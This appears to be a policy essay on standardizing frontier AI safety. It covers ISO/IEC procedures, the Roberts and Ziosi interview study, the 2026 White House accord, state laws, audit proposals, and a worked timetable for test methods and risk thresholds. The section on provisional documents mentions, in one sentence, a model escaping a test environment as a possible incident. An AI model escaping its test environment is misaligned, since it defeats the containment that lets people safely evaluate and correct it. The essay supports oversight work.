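Methods for testing models become outdated faster than duties do, but more slowly than the test questions. Instructions for checking that a task is realistic, or for giving every model the same tools, may remain useful after models have solved the original tasks. A committee could therefore standardize the method and keep the tasks in a separate list that is updated every few months, much as the IETF keeps protocol names in registries.

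### Should traditional bodies leave the frontier to others?

Roberts and Ziosi argue that organizations such as ISO and IEC should standardize established practice, which they call the "trailing edge", and leave "leading-edge" technical detail to faster institutions. Their 2025 study draws on interviews with 50 experts, including standards writers, standards users and people in rival institutions. They wanted this mix because standards writers have an interest in writing standards, and one interviewee said that some of them see everything as a problem for ISO to solve.

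Roberts and Ziosi argue that AI differs from older products. A manufacturer can build and test a shipping container using a standard that gives its dimensions and performance. But important properties of an AI model may become apparent only after people start using it, and the methods for testing it keep changing. Companies therefore need another layer of detail below the standard. Roberts and Ziosi call documents in this layer "technical specifications", a term they use for any detailed technical requirements, not only the ISO documents of that name.

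They doubt that traditional bodies can write this layer in time, since an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. They suggest that these bodies write standards for management and procedure, which auditors can certify. Groups such as MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, and governments' AI safety institutes would supply the tests. Some of these groups already have formal links to the ISO and IEC committee on AI, but the safety institutes' links appear weak.

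Roberts and Ziosi also consider two alternatives. One is to replace the traditional bodies altogether, as the IETF largely did for internet protocols. They reject this because computers cannot exchange data without a common protocol, whereas a company can sell an AI model without following a safety standard. Safety standards therefore need outside pressure, which governments and certifiers already know how to apply using ISO's documents.

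The other option is to rely more on existing fast procedures, including the PAS and the TS. Roberts and Ziosi expect these to remain far slower than consortia and safety institutes. They also fear that quicker approval would weaken the consensus process, which is the main reason to involve a traditional body.

Their evidence comes mainly from one subject, fairness in large language models, which they say is not meant to be representative. Fairness is probably among the hardest subjects to standardize, because countries disagree about both what is fair and how to measure it. One interviewee said that a system following the American "four-fifths rule", which treats a hiring rate below 80 percent of the most favored group's as possible discrimination, would be illegal in the UK. Committees should find it easier to agree on the contents of an incident report.

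Since the interviews, the committee on AI has also gained access to the ordinary PAS procedure, so it can adopt an outside organization's published text after one eight-week ballot. This is close to what Roberts and Ziosi recommend, which is that a quick institution write the text and a traditional one decide whether to endorse it. The change weakens their objection about speed for a text that already exists, but strengthens their objection about scrutiny.

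### The case for provisional documents

A provisional document could give companies and regulators common terms before they agree on what level of risk is acceptable. If one company counts a model's escape from a test environment as an incident and another counts it as a successful test, researchers can't later compare their records to find out which safeguards worked. Roberts and Ziosi say that ISO and IEC are already adding terms for advanced AI to their standard on AI concepts.

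A committee can also involve more countries than a small technical institute can. The ISO and IEC committee on AI has 45 participating members and 25 observers, and one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees called its process the most diverse they had worked in. But members from poorer countries often abstain, which limits their influence, and civil society groups and small companies struggle to pay for the time. One interviewee estimated that newcomers need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is long enough for five doublings at the current rate.

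Wider participation can slow the work too. Some interviewees said that people who could attend only some meetings reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. Publishing a text and asking everyone to comment by a fixed date would probably reduce this problem, because people could contribute without following every meeting.

The strongest argument for a formal document may be that governments know how to use one. A regulator can cite a numbered and dated text from a recognized body, as the US health records office did with HL7's trial standards. It may be reluctant to cite a benchmark that changes every month. However, a provisional text offers only part of this benefit, because it lacks a full standard's legal standing.

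### How could companies capture each process?

In the traditional process, a large company can gain influence by sending more people. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid specialists who work on standards 80 hours a week with civil society experts who can barely manage five. Some said that multinational companies place employees on several countries' committees, which can let them influence several votes because each country has one.

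Abstentions make this easier. If 20 of the AI committee's 45 participating members abstain on a PAS, 13 votes are enough to publish it, fewer than a third of the members. A company might only need to persuade a few undecided delegations to reach 13.

Faster institutions are vulnerable in a different way, because they often depend on AI companies for information, money or both. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the dependence on information. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had used this right.

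Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors move faster, which is a reasonable concern. But a standards committee can't use evidence it isn't allowed to see, and outsiders can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

It is hard to say which process companies could capture more easily. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers were largely absent from the traditional committees and preferred to work with newer institutions. This suggests that developers expect more influence there, though they may just find the work faster and more useful.

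Whether a text sets a test method or a threshold probably matters more than what type of institution writes it. Another laboratory can repeat a test and expose a method that favors one company. A lenient threshold is harder to expose, because the people who chose it can say they judged the risk differently. A company also gains most from a lenient threshold, because the threshold determines whether it can release a model. A public agency should therefore set the thresholds, even if outside experts design the tests.

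### What American companies face in 2027

Six companies have promised to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January 2027. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, all signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Under the accord, companies should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work.

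The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the ones shown in the table (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The table also includes the main dates in state law. The date for the task force's report is an estimate based on the 120 days mentioned in *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

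| Date | What is due | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The six companies form safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls | Voluntary |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect; a similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of the year | Binding |
| 31 January 2027 | The six companies have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Voluntary |
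| About 1 February 2027 | The White House AI task force reports on risks and opportunities | Advice to government |
| 2028 | Illinois begins requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers | Binding |

The companies have 59 days from the White House's announcement to their deadline for internal standards, about the length of a single PAS ballot. They can work this quickly because each company needs agreement only from its own staff. However, they may produce six different sets of standards, and none of the published commitments requires a company to make its standards public.

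The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. If Congress later adopted the January standards, American AI law could rest on a text written in two months. The companies could reduce that risk by publishing their standards with a date, a version number and a list of what they expect to change.

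The order of the deadlines is slightly odd, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to set the standards those auditors will check them against. An auditor hired early can point out a requirement that nobody could verify, but an auditor that helps write the requirements will later be judging its own work. According to Stan, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

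*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an opinion article by a professional auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors. Without them, careful auditors could lose work to others who do less and charge less. The writer has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument is sound, because a company that wants only a certificate has little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

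#### State laws

California, New York and Illinois already have laws that impose mostly procedural duties on large frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law also requires published frameworks, but incidents must be reported within 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

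The states were probably right to start with these duties. They will stay relevant as models improve, and the reports can supply evidence for later rules. A company can follow both deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Filling in several forms that define the same event differently would be less convenient, so a provisional specification would be useful for setting a common definition.

Auditors will need criteria for the Illinois audits by 2028, little more than a year away. A committee that started now could publish a PAS or a TS in that time if it agreed on the text quickly, but it probably couldn't finish a full standard. Illinois may therefore have to use provisional criteria for its first audits or let each auditor choose its own.

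### Two proposals for faster oversight

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create a body to test frontier models before release. In *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) compares this body to FINRA, the private organization that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. The body would also be able to slow the industry if necessary. AI companies would pay for it, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

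Testing would be voluntary at first and become mandatory once the process had been shown to work. This order is sensible and resembles how the health records office let companies experiment with data interfaces before requiring a particular version of FHIR. Deciding what counts as proof is difficult, however. If the body chooses the criteria after the trial, companies that did badly will argue that the process needs more time, and those companies fund the body.

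The body could instead set its criteria beforehand. For example, it might hide 20 known flaws in test models and require its evaluators to find at least 18. Because this trial would still be fairly small, an evaluator who found exactly 18 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The government could also set a date by which testing becomes mandatory unless the trial fails, so that companies gain nothing by delaying the trial.

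*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader system in which independent auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and examine its practices as a whole, including its use of unreleased models. The auditors would need access to confidential information, such as training records and interviews with staff.

Each audit would have one of four "assurance levels", so that readers know how much to rely on it. The levels range from the first, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, to the fourth, at which they can rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, roughly the best of current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the top two are not yet feasible.

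Brundage and colleagues' most useful idea for timing is that audit findings should expire when the facts behind them change. Each finding would list its assumptions, such as the model version and the safeguards in use, and would lapse automatically if one of them stopped being true. They point out that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so an annual certificate might be wrong for most of the year.

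They also match the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as management and safety culture, hold extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor fast-changing systems continuously.

To reduce capture, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They also suggest waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and research into ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they examine. Some contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from greater demand for audits, but they are also among the few people with experience in this work.

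### One possible timetable

The following timetable is an illustration, not a proposal from any standards organization. It assumes work starts in January 2027 and puts duties, test methods and thresholds in separate documents so that changing one doesn't reopen the others.

| | Duties to report incidents and keep records | Test methods | Numerical thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | PAS in 2027, then a full standard by 2030 | PAS, with the tasks in a separate list | Interim guidance |
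| Owner | The ISO and IEC committee on AI | AI safety institutes and independent evaluators write it; the committee votes on it | A public agency, with an outside panel to assess the evidence |
| Review trigger | Every three years, or after a serious incident that nobody had to report | Models approach the limit of the test, or two laboratories get different results | Every three months, or after serious harm from a model below the threshold |
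| Expiry | Three years for the PAS, none for the full standard | 18 months for the method, six months for the tasks | Six months, then a stricter default |
| Evidence to collect | Late, missing and inconsistent reports | Repeated tests, hidden flaws found, and incidents involving models that passed | Attacks that defeated safeguards, near misses and false alarms |

Incident-reporting duties can become a full standard because companies benefit from keeping the same reporting system for years. The committee should still start with a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), since the definition of an incident is likely to need correction. To test the definition, the committee could give the same 50 event descriptions to several companies and ask which events they would report. If the companies disagree about a third of the events, the definition needs work.

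#### When to start replacing a test

Test methods need an earlier trigger than most committees would choose, because a replacement takes time to write and approve. Suppose a test stops giving useful results when the best model reaches a horizon of H hours, and a replacement takes L months. The owner should start work when the horizon reaches

H / 2^(L / 3.6)

If the test works up to 100 hours, and a new version needs ten weeks of writing and an eight-week ballot, the lead time L is about 4.1 months. The owner should then start the new version when the best model's horizon reaches 45 hours. If horizons doubled every seven months instead, the owner could wait until 66 hours.

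The list of tasks can change without a ballot, so most updates would be much quicker than this. The owner should keep some tasks secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model on them.

#### How much margin does a threshold need?

A threshold has to allow for growth between reviews and for errors in measurement. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous at a certain time horizon. This is a simplification, since the horizon measures software tasks and not the ability to cause harm. With reviews every six months, capability could grow about 3.2-fold before the agency looked again. The horizon could also be too low by a factor of 2.3. Together these give

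3.2 × 2.3 ≈ 7.3

so the agency would have to set the threshold at about one-seventh of the dangerous level. With reviews every three months, growth between them falls to 1.8-fold, and the threshold could be about a quarter of that level. Companies would therefore have a reason to support frequent reviews, because more frequent reviews would allow less restrictive thresholds.

If the threshold simply lapsed when the agency missed its deadline, companies that dislike it would gain from delay. A stricter default should therefore apply, requiring an outside assessment of every new frontier model before release until the agency renews or changes the threshold. Chrome's automatic shut-off for experimental features works on the same principle.

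The agency would also need enough staff to complete four reviews a year. Without them, the stricter default would apply most of the time, and companies would reasonably complain that they were held to it because the government was slow. Using the same outside evaluators for the tests and the threshold reviews would save money, but the agency should make the final decision itself.

### What if severe harm comes before learning?

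Provisional specifications work only if people can survive and correct their early mistakes, which may not be true of frontier AI. In the battery example, a weak fire test might lead to some house fires before the committee fixed the test. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could cause far more harm before the standard's first review.

Progress could also accelerate. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed most of the increase to AI systems helping with AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If the doubling time for horizons fell to 1.8 months, horizons would grow about tenfold between six-monthly reviews,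 and a threshold with a sevenfold margin would no longer be safe.

A good safety record would provide little reassurance. Suppose each new frontier model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and companies released 50 a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5 percent a year. But there would be an 86 percent chance of three years passing without one, and by then many people would have concluded the rules were too strict.

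Near misses could provide evidence much sooner. If there were 100 near misses for every catastrophe, the same 50 releases would produce about five near misses in the first year. This is the main reason to begin with incident reporting, and to include incidents during testing and internal use. Brundage and colleagues note that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. But near misses help only if they share the catastrophe's causes, and some dangers may give no such warning.

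The agency can also test for danger instead of waiting for reports. As in the polyoma experiment, evaluators can make harm easier under containment, in this case by removing a model's safeguards in an isolated system to see what it can do. These tests produce evidence before release, but only about dangers that somebody has thought to test for.

For the most serious risks, the first threshold should therefore be strict, with a clear procedure for relaxing it. This would delay useful products. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a company and its customers $200 million, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 5,000. Nobody can currently estimate such a small change reliably, so the agency would have to rely on judgment and should state this openly.

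No review schedule can handle a danger that comes without warning and can't be corrected afterward. NIH banned the genetic engineering experiments it considered most dangerous from the start, rather than waiting for experience with them. A government could likewise prohibit a short list of frontier AI activities until a developer had shown that they were safe. It would have to write that list into law, because a standards committee cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model.
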